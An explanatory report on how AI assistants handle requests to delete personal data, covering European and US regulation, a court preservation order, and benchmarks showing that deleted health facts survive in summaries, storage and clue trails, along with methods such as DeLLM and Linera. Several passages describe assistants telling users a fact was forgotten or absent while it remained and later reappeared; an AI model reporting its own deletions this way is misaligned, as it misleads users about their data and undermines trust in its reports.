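The European Data Protection Board coordinated a review of how organisations handle deletion requests. Thirty-two data protection authorities sent out a common questionnaire starting in March 2025, and 764 controllers answered. Nine authorities conducted formal investigations, while the others mostly gathered facts. Almost two-thirds rated compliance as average, and the authorities reported seven recurring problems.

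| Problem | What the authorities found |
|---|---|
| No current internal procedure | 17 authorities raised this. Some controllers couldn't find all the data about a person, and some treated closing an account as erasure |
| Poor training | Staff didn't always recognise an erasure request, or missed the deadline |
| Too little information | 13 authorities found controllers that didn't properly explain the right or how to use it |
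| Misused exceptions | Some controllers applied an exception automatically, without looking at the case |
| Unclear retention periods | One controller applied its longest period to all its processing |
| Backups | Half of the authorities had concerns. Many controllers had no procedure for erasure requests and left backups out by default |
| Weak anonymisation | Some controllers masked part of the data, or replaced names with codes, and counted this as deletion |

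Of the controllers that did deal with backups, some waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, and some replaced the personal data with random characters. One had a tool that pulled a person's data out of every system at the end of the retention period, moved it to where employees couldn't access it, and erased it a month later. The Board has not yet defined how much delay is "undue" for a backup, but says it may issue guidance.

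The finding on retention periods conflicts with common American advice. In the trade article *HIPAA Records Retention*, an adviser named Ustin recommends keeping all records for the longest minimum period that any applicable law requires, because a single period is easier to manage than a decision about each record. In Europe, that would breach the storage limitation principle for every record that isn't needed that long. An operator that serves both markets can't use one schedule unless it sorts its memories by type.

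Weak anonymisation is a particular danger when an assistant remembers conversations. If an operator replaced Maria's name with a code and kept the rest for statistics, her remarks could still identify her. They could also identify her after de-identification under HIPAA's safe harbor method.

The exercise is at best a rough guide to AI companies. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and fewer than one in ten replied. Public bodies sent 431 of the replies, and most of the controllers that replied had not received any erasure requests in two years. An assistant with millions of users would receive requests constantly. Organizations that handle many requests usually have better procedures, but they also make more mistakes in total.

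Penalties for individual failures have been small. The Netherlands fined a company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests, and a Finnish court reduced a parking company's fine, imposed partly for failing to delete data, from €75,000 to €70,000.

### When a company has to keep data

Many legal duties to keep data cover only certain records. Hospitals must keep medical records, companies must keep invoices for tax, and HIPAA requires a hospital to retain signed authorizations for six years. Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, providers of those systems will also have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. An operator can, for example, keep the invoice for Maria's subscription without keeping anything she typed.

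European authorities check whether a company that claims a legal duty to keep data actually has one. Malta's authority ordered a car insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy, because no law required the insurer to keep it.

Companies also keep data as a precaution. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, since some attacks are spread over many requests and can't be detected from a single one. OpenAI has previewed a safety system that keeps no data for eligible business and API customers (companies that build its models into their own products), but it does not cover people who use ordinary ChatGPT. A hospital's choice between these suppliers would affect how long a copy of Maria's question is kept outside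 its own systems.

### The order to preserve deleted chats

A court can suspend deletion altogether. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, and they wanted evidence that people used ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. Four months later, she found that OpenAI still had not said whether it would do either.

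On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order expressly included logs that users asked OpenAI to delete and logs that privacy laws might require it to delete.

Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider and explained her concern. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence, and the remaining chats would then no longer be a fair sample.

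In its objection, OpenAI (2025) replied that nobody had shown that users did this. It already held tens of billions of chats for sampling, and it argued that the publishers had in effect conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats for this reason.

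OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out who was affected:

| Service | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted chats? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes, including temporary chats |
| API, ordinary terms | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI never stored the data |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |

The order therefore applied to a question asked in a personal account, but not to the same question asked by a patient through a hospital's assistant on an exempt service.

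OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users were.

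If Maria, in Seattle, had deleted a chat about sertraline in June 2025, OpenAI would have kept it under this agreement. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the stored logs, and only to meet legal obligations.

If Maria had deleted the chat in Lisbon, OpenAI would have kept it for up to four and a half months against her wishes, and it is doubtful that the GDPR allowed this. The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or national law, so an American order doesn't qualify. The exception for legal claims might apply, but only to data needed for the claim, and OpenAI itself argued that almost none of the data met that test. On its own page, OpenAI answers the question of whether the order violates the GDPR by saying that it must follow the law and is challenging the order. The exemption in the October agreement also depends on where a request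 came from, so it would not cover a chat that Maria wrote and deleted on a trip to New York that summer.

Stein also upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs and rejected its privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", as a lawyer put it in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the accusations include deleting ChatGPT logs. OpenAI denied under oath in 2025 that it had deleted any data because of the lawsuit. A company that deletes data promptly, as it promised users, therefore runs some legal risk in American courts.

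### Data a company has already used for training

A model's weights may contain no record to delete. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only statistical relations between fragments of words. On that view, Maria's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model. However, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had already recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses word for word from an earlier model, GPT-2.

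The European Data Protection Board took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish authority's request. It did not accept that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

- The likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
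- The likelihood of obtaining such data through questions to the model, even by accident, is insignificant too.

The company must be able to show this, for example with documents on how it filtered the training data and how the model resisted attempts to extract that data. If it can, the GDPR doesn't apply to the weights, so Maria has no right to erasure there. If it can't, holding the weights counts as storing her data, and Article 17 applies in principle.

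If Maria validly consented to the operator training on her chats and later withdrew that consent, the training remains lawful, but the operator would need another legal ground to keep any personal data left in the weights. If the operator never had valid consent, the training was unlawful. The Board says authorities may then fine the operator or order it to erase the unlawful part of the training data. Where that isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model. An operator that makes the model truly anonymous before using it can keep the unlawful training from affecting later use. The Board left special category data out of its analysis, so it is unclear how these rules apply to health chats.

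American regulators have gone further in practice. In several settlements, the FTC has made companies give up what they built with data they should not have had:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the settlement required |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app (2021) | It kept photos after users deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and used users' photos to develop face recognition | Delete the photos, and the models and algorithms developed with them |
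| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | Delete the data, destroy the algorithms derived from them, and pay $1.5 million |
| Amazon, for Alexa (2023) | It kept written transcripts of children's speech after parents asked it to delete the recordings | Pay $25 million, and not use data subject to deletion requests to create or improve products |

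The Alexa case is the closest to Maria's, because a saved memory is made from a chat roughly as a transcript is made from a recording. An operator that deletes her message but keeps the memory made from it risks the same accusation.

These settlements bind only the companies that signed them, and Maria could not demand one herself. None of them involved a general language model with hundreds of millions of users. The FTC would find it much harder to justify destroying such a model over a small share of its training data, and a court might consider the remedy disproportionate. Still, if OpenAI trained on health chats that users wrote under its July promise, and the FTC considered this unfair, the agency could ask for the same remedy.

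HIPAA's return-or-destroy duty raises a similar question for a model tuned on a hospital's chats. The regulation doesn't mention model weights. If the model could reproduce a patient's details, the company would have trouble justifying keeping it after the contract ended, so the contract should specify whether the company may keep the model.

An operator can limit the problem by recording which chats went into which version of a model. It could then leave Maria's chats out of the next version and retire the old one on a fixed date. Without the record, the operator could not tell her whether her diagnosis was ever in the training data.

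## Why a deleted health fact can still be recovered

Maria wants the assistant to forget that she has depression, but the controls operators provide delete records. Separate buttons remove a chat, a saved memory or a connected hospital. Her depression may appear in all of these, and other messages may imply it without mentioning it. Even if she used every button correctly, someone could still work out the diagnosis from what remains.

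### What the delete buttons reach

The controls in the three best-known consumer assistants work on different units.

| What Maria does | What goes | Where the diagnosis may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects her hospital in ChatGPT | The synced records, within 30 days | Chats that discussed the records, and memories made from those chats |
| Marks depression as no longer current in ChatGPT | Its place among her active conditions | The synced record and her chats |
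| Deletes a saved memory in ChatGPT | That memory | The chat it came from |
| Removes a fact from Copilot's "Saved memories" | That entry | The chat in which she mentioned it |
| Deletes a single message in Gemini | That message and the reply | Later replies that drew on it |

Ohrimenko points out that ChatGPT has no button for deleting a single message. If Maria mentioned her diagnosis halfway through a long chat about her half-marathon, deleting that message would mean deleting the whole chat, including her training plan.

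Many people will ask the assistant in the chat to forget a fact instead of using the settings. Ohrimenko tried this in August 2026 with ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In ChatGPT, the fact came back in the next exchange. Copilot removed the fact from its saved memories and told the user it would not retain it, but a later reply referred to it because the chat history still contained the original message.

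In the Gemini example, a user said that they lived in Paris, then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether they could swim there and which museums to visit. The user then used the delete button to remove the statement and the question about the river, along with Gemini's replies, so the word "Paris" no longer appeared. The remaining replies still named the Seine and the Louvre. When the user asked for help with a job application that included a question about their preferred city, Gemini wrote Paris.

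Ohrimenko informed the vendors, who acknowledged the reports and the planned publication date. Their acknowledgment does not mean they accept that the behavior is a fault, and OpenAI already tells users that they may have to delete the chat in which they shared a fact.

Each demonstration is a single conversation, so it shows that a forgotten fact can return but not how often. Ohrimenko also ran a larger test, in which a small model, GPT-5-nano, received ten facts about each of 100 invented people and then a request to remove one of the facts. The software kept giving the model the whole conversation. The model answered questions about the fact it should have forgotten correctly 98.5% of the time, compared with 100% before the request. In a second test with longer passages, accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after the request, perhaps because the request repeated the fact and put it closer to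 the question.

A typed request to forget a health fact achieves little unless the software acts on it. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that a system that only told the model to disregard a fact still revealed it in response to 17.0% of 1,053 direct questions. Four systems that deleted the stored text revealed the fact less than 1% of the time. But direct questions are the easiest test to pass. A deleted fact can still be recovered if the model has copied it, the storage software hasn't physically removed it, or other messages imply it.

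### Copies the model wrote

Ding and colleagues note that nothing in current agents prevents a deleted record from surviving in a summary or other derived form. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how often this happens. They took a published set of very long two-person conversations and inserted secrets, such as a new door code and the name of a building manager, into about a quarter of the sessions. A language model then wrote summaries and lists of facts, as a persistent assistant would.

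A model with 1.5 billion parameters copied the exact secret into a memory for 14 of 35 secrets, and a model with 7 billion did so for 60 of 71. The researchers then destroyed the encryption keys for the original messages, which made the messages permanently unreadable, but an attacker with access to all the files could still recover 67 of the 71 secrets from what the larger model had written.

A diagnosis can be recovered from many different wordings, whereas a door code can be recovered only if the model copies it exactly or almost exactly. "Takes sertraline for depression", "avoids ibuprofen because of medication" and "low mood improving since spring" would all help someone recover Maria's diagnosis.

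The model's weights can hold a copy too, if the operator trained on her chats. Removing the fact from the weights doesn't help while the memory store still has it. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested two open models, each trained separately with three methods to forget the answers to certain questions. With a persistent memory, five of the six resulting versions became better at answering those questions.

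### What the storage software keeps

Deleting a database entry usually means the software stops showing it. In SQLite, a common database, Ameur and colleagues found the text of all 35 deleted messages in parts of the file that SQLite had marked as free but not yet overwritten. Backups made before the deletion also hold the text.

Deleted embeddings can also remain in a database. Many vector databases link similar embeddings in a graph to speed up searches. Removing an embedding means repairing the graph, so the software often just marks it as deleted and skips it in the results, which is called *soft deletion*. Ameur and colleagues removed these marks and compared the restored embeddings with 100 candidate sentences for each of 35 secrets. They picked the right sentence for 26.

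An attacker may be able to reconstruct soft-deleted items without a list of candidates. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) describes doing this with a model that converts embeddings back into text. A single pass took about 31 milliseconds per record and gave 98.4% of the quality that the method eventually reached. At that speed, one machine could process more than 100,000 records in an hour.

Some software keeps deleted text by design. Version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source program that developers use to add memory to their assistants, writes the old text of each deleted memory into a history table. Ameur and colleagues gave it six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, then searched for memories about those secrets and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. In a longer run with 60 messages, mem0 deleted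 20 memories, and its history table still held six secrets.

These tests ran on the researchers' own machines, so they don't show what OpenAI, Microsoft or Google keep on their servers. The leftover data wouldn't lead the assistant to bring up Maria's depression, because the assistant's search doesn't cover it. It matters if somebody steals the files or a court orders the operator to hand over what it has. To promise deletion, an operator has to know what every component does with old data, including software that someone else wrote.

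### A trail of ordinary messages

Suppose that the operator finds every copy and overwrites every disk. Maria's other messages may still give the diagnosis away. Imagine that her history contains the message in which she stated it, and also these five:

| Message | Kind of clue |
|---|---|
| "Remind me to collect my repeat prescription on Monday" | Pharmacy |
| "The pharmacy had run out, and I can't miss a day" | Pharmacy |
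| "Keep Thursday at four free, that's my therapist" | Therapy |
| "My therapist is away, so I can run on Thursday" | Therapy |
| "The new tablets make me queasy and won't do much for a month" | Side effects |

Nobody could be sure of her diagnosis from any one of these messages. But suppose a careful reader could work it out from two clues of different kinds. For example, someone who sees a therapist and takes tablets that need a month to work is probably taking an antidepressant. The five messages then contain eight revealing pairs. To forget the diagnosis, the operator has to delete the original statement and at least one message from every pair. It can do this by deleting as few as three of the five messages: the remark about side effects, and either both pharmacy messages or both therapy messages.

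Zhang and colleagues define forgetting in this way in MemCut, the benchmark that included their experiment with scattered clues. Let *D* be the messages that state the secret, *𝒮* the collection of all minimal combinations of clues that imply it, and *X* the messages that the operator deletes. The deletion succeeds if

*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S* in *𝒮*.

To keep a deleted health fact from being recovered, the assistant must delete every message that states it and at least one message from every combination that would be enough to infer it. Other messages that hint at the fact can stay.

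An assistant that searches its memory for "depression" is unlikely to meet this condition. It would probably find Maria's statement, the two messages about her therapist, and a question about the Great Depression that she asked for her niece's homework. If it deleted all four, the pharmacy messages and the remark about side effects would remain, leaving two of the eight pairs intact. If Maria then asked what conditions it had on record for her, its search might miss these messages. In that case, it would answer that it had none, and she would believe the deletion had worked.

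Clues that reveal an illness count as health data under EU law, so a European operator would also need a legal ground for keeping them. It might have one, since Maria presumably still wants her prescription reminders. But she can't decide whether to keep the reminders unless the operator shows her what they reveal.

### MemCut's results after deletion

The trails in MemCut are longer than Maria's. The researchers designed the secrets and their clues by hand and had GPT-6 turn them into 15 conversations. A typical secret has eight clues, which form about 16 minimal combinations that are each enough to reveal it. About 27 other messages look relevant but don't help reveal the secret. Breaking every combination requires deleting three well-chosen clues on average, and never more than five.

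For each of the 456 secrets, a deletion procedure acts on a fresh copy of the memory store. A model then answers a four-choice question about the secret. It may decline to answer, and it must choose correctly with the options in two different orders. The researchers ask the question under two conditions:

- *Native recovery* is the share of secrets that the model recovers through the assistant's own search.
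- *Residual recovery* is the share that the same model recovers when the researchers hand it every surviving item that came from the statement or the clues.

Native recovery shows what Maria would notice if she tested the assistant, while residual recovery shows what the store still supports. The *hidden-risk share* is the gap between them as a proportion of residual recovery:

hidden-risk share = (residual − native) / residual

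The simplest procedure deletes the statement and everything derived from it. Two others also delete ten more messages, chosen from the twenty that the assistant's search returns for the request. One deletes the ten highest-ranked, and the other lets the model choose. Ten should be plenty, because no secret requires deleting more than five clues.

The table covers the whole test for one combination, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a store that keeps every message word for word and searches them one at a time. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

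| After | Native recovery | Residual recovery | Hidden-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 433 of 456 (95.0%) | 456 of 456 (100%) | 5.0% |
| Deleting the statement | 273 (59.9%) | 448 (98.2%) | 39.1% |
| Also deleting the ten top-ranked messages | 103 (22.6%) | 274 (60.1%) | 62.4% |
| Or also deleting ten that the model chose | 47 (10.3%) | 202 (44.3%) | 76.7% |

In the last row, the assistant could still answer questions about 47 secrets, so someone who tested it by asking would conclude that it had forgotten the other 409. Given the surviving clues, the same model recovered 202. The hidden-risk share, the fraction of those 202 secrets that the ordinary test missed, is (202 − 47) / 202, or 76.7%.

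The researchers repeated this with five memory designs and four models, adding Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiMo-V2.5. In all 20 combinations, deleting only the statement left residual recovery between 85% and 99%. After ten further deletions chosen by the model, it was still between 39% and 76%. The ranges below cover the four models after those ten deletions.

| Memory design | What it keeps | Native | Residual | Hidden-risk share |
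|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn RAG | Every message, searched one at a time | 8–11% | 41–46% | 76–82% |
| Session RAG | Every message, searched by whole session | 4–11% | 54–64% | 83–92% |
| MemoryBank | Every message, plus daily summaries | 13–17% | 72–76% | 78–82% |
| Nemori | Narratives rewritten from the conversation | 25–33% | 52–57% | 41–56% |
| LightMem | Consolidated summaries without the original text | 20–23% | 39–43% | 45–50% |

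A user who tested these designs by asking questions would probably rate Session RAG best, because its answers revealed the fewest secrets. Yet more secrets could be recovered from its store than from Turn RAG's, which holds exactly the same text. Nemori seems worse than both when a user asks, since its narratives bring several clues together and its search finds them easily, but this at least makes the failure visible. Summaries aren't the only problem, because secrets could also be recovered from the Session RAG and Turn RAG stores, which contain only verbatim text.

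### Why ten more deletions were not enough

The search that supplies candidates for deletion looks for messages that resemble the deletion request, but clues to a secret often don't resemble it. The twenty candidates contained only about half of a secret's clues. In one comparison, deleting all twenty instead of ten lowered residual recovery by only 1.4 percentage points and removed about ten more irrelevant messages per secret. Letting the model choose ten messages from sixty candidates instead of twenty lowered residual recovery by 12.5 points and removed slightly fewer irrelevant messages.

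In one of the researchers' examples, a deletion fails because the search misses some of the relevant messages. A user asks the assistant to forget that a firm their company hired belongs to the wife of the company's chief financial officer. The secret can be inferred from four links: the company hired the firm, a certain woman owns it, she is married to a certain man, and he is the chief financial officer. Two messages support each link, and deleting both messages for any one link would prevent the inference. The search returned twenty candidates, but only two were useful, and they supported different links. The model deleted both, but the other message for each link survived, so the secret could still be inferred. The deletion worked only when the search returned fifty candidates, including a booking for the couple's wedding anniversary.

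Secrets built as chains like this were the hardest to forget. Excluding results for Session RAG, the model still recovered an average of 72% of them after the ten chosen deletions, compared with 24% of secrets that required adding up several values. Health facts can easily form chains. One message might name the person Maria sees on Thursdays, and another, about a parking fine, might name the clinic where that person works. Neither message contains any word she would use when asking the assistant to forget her depression.

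In the three designs that write their own memories, about six in ten of the messages the model selected for deletion were unrelated to the secret. Maria could therefore lose her running plan while traces of the secret remain.

### What the other forgetting benchmarks add

Wang and Zhang tested pictures as well as text. They invented people with 20 facts each, had a model generate matching pictures, and deleted half of the facts about each person. Given the text of the remaining facts, a model recovered 18.3% of 300 deleted ones. Given only the pictures attached to other facts, it recovered 12.0%, and with neither it recovered none. In one case the assistant had to forget that a user liked diving in warm tropical water, but the user's other pictures included a dive watch and a coral reef. If Maria photographed her kitchen counter to ask about a recipe, a box of sertraline in the background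 would give the assistant a similar clue to a health fact she had deleted.

Nearly half of the facts recoverable from the pictures could not be recovered from the text, so an operator that checks only text would miss them. Using a second model to detect revealing pictures reduced recovery from 12.0% to 2.0%, but the model also marked about a fifth of the remaining pictures for removal.

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tests the more basic question of whether the stated fact itself disappears from the top ten search results. Its benchmark, ForgetEval, has 1,000 simple cases and 385 deliberately awkward ones. On the simple cases, two stores, including Yang's own, passed more than 99%, and mem0 passed 88.8%. On the awkward cases, all three passed between 63% and 68%.

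All three failed all 40 cases in which a sentence held two facts and only one had to change. Yang's store passed 2 of 38 cases in which only the capitals, spacing or punctuation of an identifier changed, and none of the 38 in which a name appeared in a different script. mem0 passed about half of each kind, but was much worse at telling apart two identifiers that began alike, so it tended to delete the wrong person's data or fail to delete the right person's. Maria might write "sertraline" in one message, "Zoloft", a brand name for the same drug, in the next, and "my SSRI" in a third. A deletion tool that misses a change of spacing seems unlikely to connect these terms.

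*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests deletion requests made in ordinary language, using 50 long dialogues and 1,742 questions. Deleted information could still be retrieved in this test too.

### How far invented conversations represent real ones

The people and conversations in MemCut, MemLeak and ForgetEval are all invented, so their results don't measure how likely Maria's diagnosis is to survive deletion. MemCut deliberately includes trails that are sufficient to recover the deleted fact. In a real history, some secrets will have no trail, and others will have clues that make a fact likely without proving it. Wang and Zhang did not plant sufficient clues, and their 18.3% is far below MemCut's 85–99% after a comparable deletion. The lower figure is probably closer to what happens when facts about a person merely tend to occur together, but it comes from short profiles of 20 facts,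 and Maria's history covers two years.

MemCut's residual test also makes a deleted fact easier to recover than it would be for a thief with a copy of Maria's memory store. The researchers give the model the relevant items without the thousands of messages around them, and they offer the true answer among four options. On the other hand, they chose the four models partly for speed, and a stronger one with time to read the whole store might find connections that these missed. The conversations are also unusually dense, with nearly 3,000 messages over an average of six weeks. Most people write to an assistant much less, which would leave fewer clues but also fewer irrelevant messages to hide them.

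Zhang and colleagues present these simple deletion procedures, which reuse the assistant's existing search, as a baseline. The results therefore show how badly ordinary components delete facts, not the best an operator could achieve. An operator could record which messages went into each memory, or encrypt memories so that destroying one key makes all the copies unreadable. Neither method would affect the pharmacy messages, because Maria wrote them herself and no model derived them from the diagnosis.

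Operators hold the real histories that would show how common such trails are. But to test whether Maria's store still reveals her depression, an operator would have to give a model the fact she wanted forgotten and have it search two years of her messages for evidence. The operator would need her permission and would then have to delete the record of the test.

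## Methods for erasing a fact and everything derived from it

To erase Maria's diagnosis, an operator has to find the messages that state it and then remove whatever the model wrote after reading them. Software can search for this text by its wording, keep a record of what the model read, or encrypt the memories so that one deletion makes all the related memories unreadable. The thorough methods can also destroy much that Maria wanted to keep.

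### Searching for the fact

The simplest method reuses the search that already finds memories for the model:

1. The software turns Maria's request into an embedding.
2. It compares this embedding with that of every stored item and gives each item a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match.
3. It deletes every item that scores above a fixed threshold.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. Ohrimenko tried five thresholds on conversations with 20 invented people, each of whom asked the assistant to forget one fact. At a threshold of 0.2, the model still correctly answered 9% of the questions about forgotten facts, and its accuracy on the facts people wanted to keep fell from 100% to 86%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 removed the forgotten facts almost completely but reduced accuracy on the other facts to 25.8%.

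No single threshold suits every conversation. At 0.4, the model could still answer roughly half of the questions about forgotten facts in this test. In a set of older conversations written by people, it could answer 18% at the same threshold, close to the 13% that a model with no memory scored by guessing.

Some of the memory programs compared in *LEDGER* (2026) delete only by record number, so their delete function removes nothing when a request only describes the fact. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, a program called A-MEM could overwrite its notes but not delete them. It nearly always succeeded when users asked it to replace a fact, but most of the facts they asked it to delete survived. Having a model choose which search results to delete helps, but in the MemCut benchmark a model could still recover 39–76% of secrets afterward.

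### Recording what the model read

Ohrimenko's own system, DeLLM, doesn't rely on wording to decide which replies used a fact. It sits between the user and the model, and whenever the model writes a reply, DeLLM records which messages it supplied as context. If Maria deletes a message *m*, DeLLM also deletes every reply that had *m* in its context, every reply that had one of those replies in its context, and so on. Ohrimenko calls the whole group the *dependence set* of *m*:

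Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m′*), for every *m′* whose context included *m*

Suppose Maria writes four messages, numbered 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the model's replies have the even numbers. In message 1 she mentions that she takes sertraline for depression. She asks in message 3 whether she can take ibuprofen for her knee, in message 5 how fast to run her half-marathon, and in message 7 for a packing list for the race weekend.

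| Reply | Messages in its context | Does deleting message 1 delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, a confirmation | 1 | Yes |
| 4, a warning about ibuprofen | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6, a running pace | 5 | No |
| 8, a packing list with paracetamol | 4 and 7 | Yes, because reply 4 was in its context |

The dependence set of message 1 is {1, 2, 4, 8}. DeLLM deletes the packing list, although the model wrote it without receiving message 1 and might have suggested paracetamol anyway. The software can't determine whether the model used a message, so it counts the message as used. It keeps Maria's own questions.

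This rule works only if the context is small. Most chat programs always give the model the latest exchange. Reply 4 would then depend on reply 2, reply 6 on reply 4, and so on, and deleting message 1 would delete every reply in the chat. A running summary that goes into every prompt has the same effect. Maria could lose two years of replies by deleting one sentence from her first week. DeLLM therefore supplies at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the new one, instead of automatically including recent messages.

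Ohrimenko tested deletion on short personal facts about 100 invented people and on longer facts about invented authors. The table gives the share of questions that two small OpenAI models answered correctly with DeLLM.

| Facts and model | Forgotten facts, before | Forgotten facts, after | Same questions, model with no memory | Other facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 2.5% | 1% | 100%, 100% |
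| Personal, GPT-5-nano | 100% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 99.7%, 100% |
| Authors, GPT-4.1-nano | 95% | 27.5% | 32.5% | 83.5%, 89.3% |
| Authors, GPT-5-nano | 92.5% | 37.5% | 35% | 76.3%, 85.3% |

Even a model with no memory got about a third of the questions about the authors right, because some are easy to guess. After deletion, DeLLM did about as well as that model, and its answers about other facts did not get worse.

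The small context lowered accuracy somewhat in ordinary use. On 100 conversations of five sessions each, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 84% when the model received the whole conversation. On the author facts, which add up to a much longer text, DeLLM answered 89% correctly, compared with 68% when the model received the full text.

In these tests, users specified exactly which statement to delete. With a real request, the software would still have to search for the statement, which raises the threshold problem. DeLLM also links messages only to replies, so it has no link between Maria's diagnosis and a message in which she mentions her therapist. Ohrimenko suggests showing users everything the software intends to delete, with the reason for each item, and asking them to confirm. Maria could then see why her packing list was included.

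### Rebuilding what a deletion takes away

A summary of Maria's month might draw on 200 messages, only one of which mentions depression. Deleting the whole summary removes the diagnosis but also her training plan. The operator can instead have the model regenerate the summary from the other 199 messages.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, compared ways of handling such summaries. They planted invented codes in 50 long chat histories and had a model extract key facts from each session. When they deleted only the original messages, about one code in five could still be recovered from the summaries, the same as with no deletion. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, removing the code from them, or replacing it with a marker each reduced recovery to zero. The test detected only exact copies of the codes, so it would have missed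 a paraphrase, and a diagnosis is much easier to paraphrase than a code.

Real memories form longer chains, in which a profile draws on summaries that draw on other summaries. MemoRepair, a system that Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe, deals with the chain in a fixed order:

1. It takes the deleted item and everything derived from it out of use, so that the assistant can't rely on any of it during the repair.
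2. It tries to rebuild each derived item from material that the deletion did not affect.
3. It checks each new version.
4. It puts a new version back into use only if everything that version depends on has also passed.

In tests of six existing memory programs, 69.8–94.3% of affected items stayed in use after a source was deleted or changed. With MemoRepair, none did, because it withdraws everything listed in its provenance record. This result holds only if that record is complete.

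After deletions, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the items that looked repairable in one benchmark and only 5.1% in another. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%, because many items had no basis once their source was gone. For example, nothing supports "Avoids ibuprofen because of medication" without Maria's message about sertraline.

An operator could also rerun the assistant's history as if the fact had never come up. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, do this for agents that work through long tasks. Their software finds the step *τ* at which the fact entered, restores the agent's saved state from just before it, and repeats the rest without the fact. In a session of *T* steps, it repeats *T* − *τ* + 1 steps, so removing a password pasted at step 901 of 1,000 means repeating 100. This method did as well as a complete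 restart in the researchers' leak tests, with up to nine times less computation.

Replay suits mistakes that people notice quickly. Maria mentioned her diagnosis in her first week, so the software would have to rerun almost two years of conversations. Many of her messages respond to replies that would change, and the rerun couldn't take back an email the assistant had sent.

### Destroying a key instead of every copy

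A provenance record can list all the memories that came from a message, but the software still has to delete each one, and old copies may survive in backups and unused parts of a database. Encryption avoids that problem by scrambling the text with a *key*, a long random number needed to restore it. If an operator destroys the only key to a message, the message becomes unreadable everywhere, even in backups that nobody can edit.

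Giving each message its own key isn't enough, however. Destroying the key to Maria's message about sertraline would leave "avoids ibuprofen because of medication" readable, because that entry has a different key. Linera, which Ameur and colleagues published in November 2026, solves this by making the key of each memory depend on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it:

1. The operator holds one small master secret, from which the software can compute a separate key for every message.
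2. When the model writes a memory, the software lists everything in its context. It computes the new memory's key by mixing the keys of all those items with a number that belongs to the new memory alone. Nobody can work out the result if even one ingredient is missing.
3. When Maria forgets a message, the software replaces the master secret with a version that can still compute every key except the one for that message.
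4. Every memory written from that message now lacks an ingredient, so its key is lost as well. The same happens to memories written from those memories.

The software can make derived memories unreadable without finding them. Linera encrypts embeddings in a similar way so that they can't be used to reconstruct the text. In a store with a million items, a typical request took about nine milliseconds.

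To compare Linera with other methods, the researchers planted 71 secrets in long conversations, deleted them all with each method, then gave an attacker every file and all the current keys.

| Method | Secrets the attacker recovered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each message | 67 of 71 |
| Linera, linking each memory only to the three most similar items in its context | 13 of 71, by topic only |
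| Linera, linking each memory to everything in its context | 0 of 71 |

DeLLM and Linera assume that the model used everything it received because, as the third row shows, an attempt to pick out the items that mattered missed some of them.

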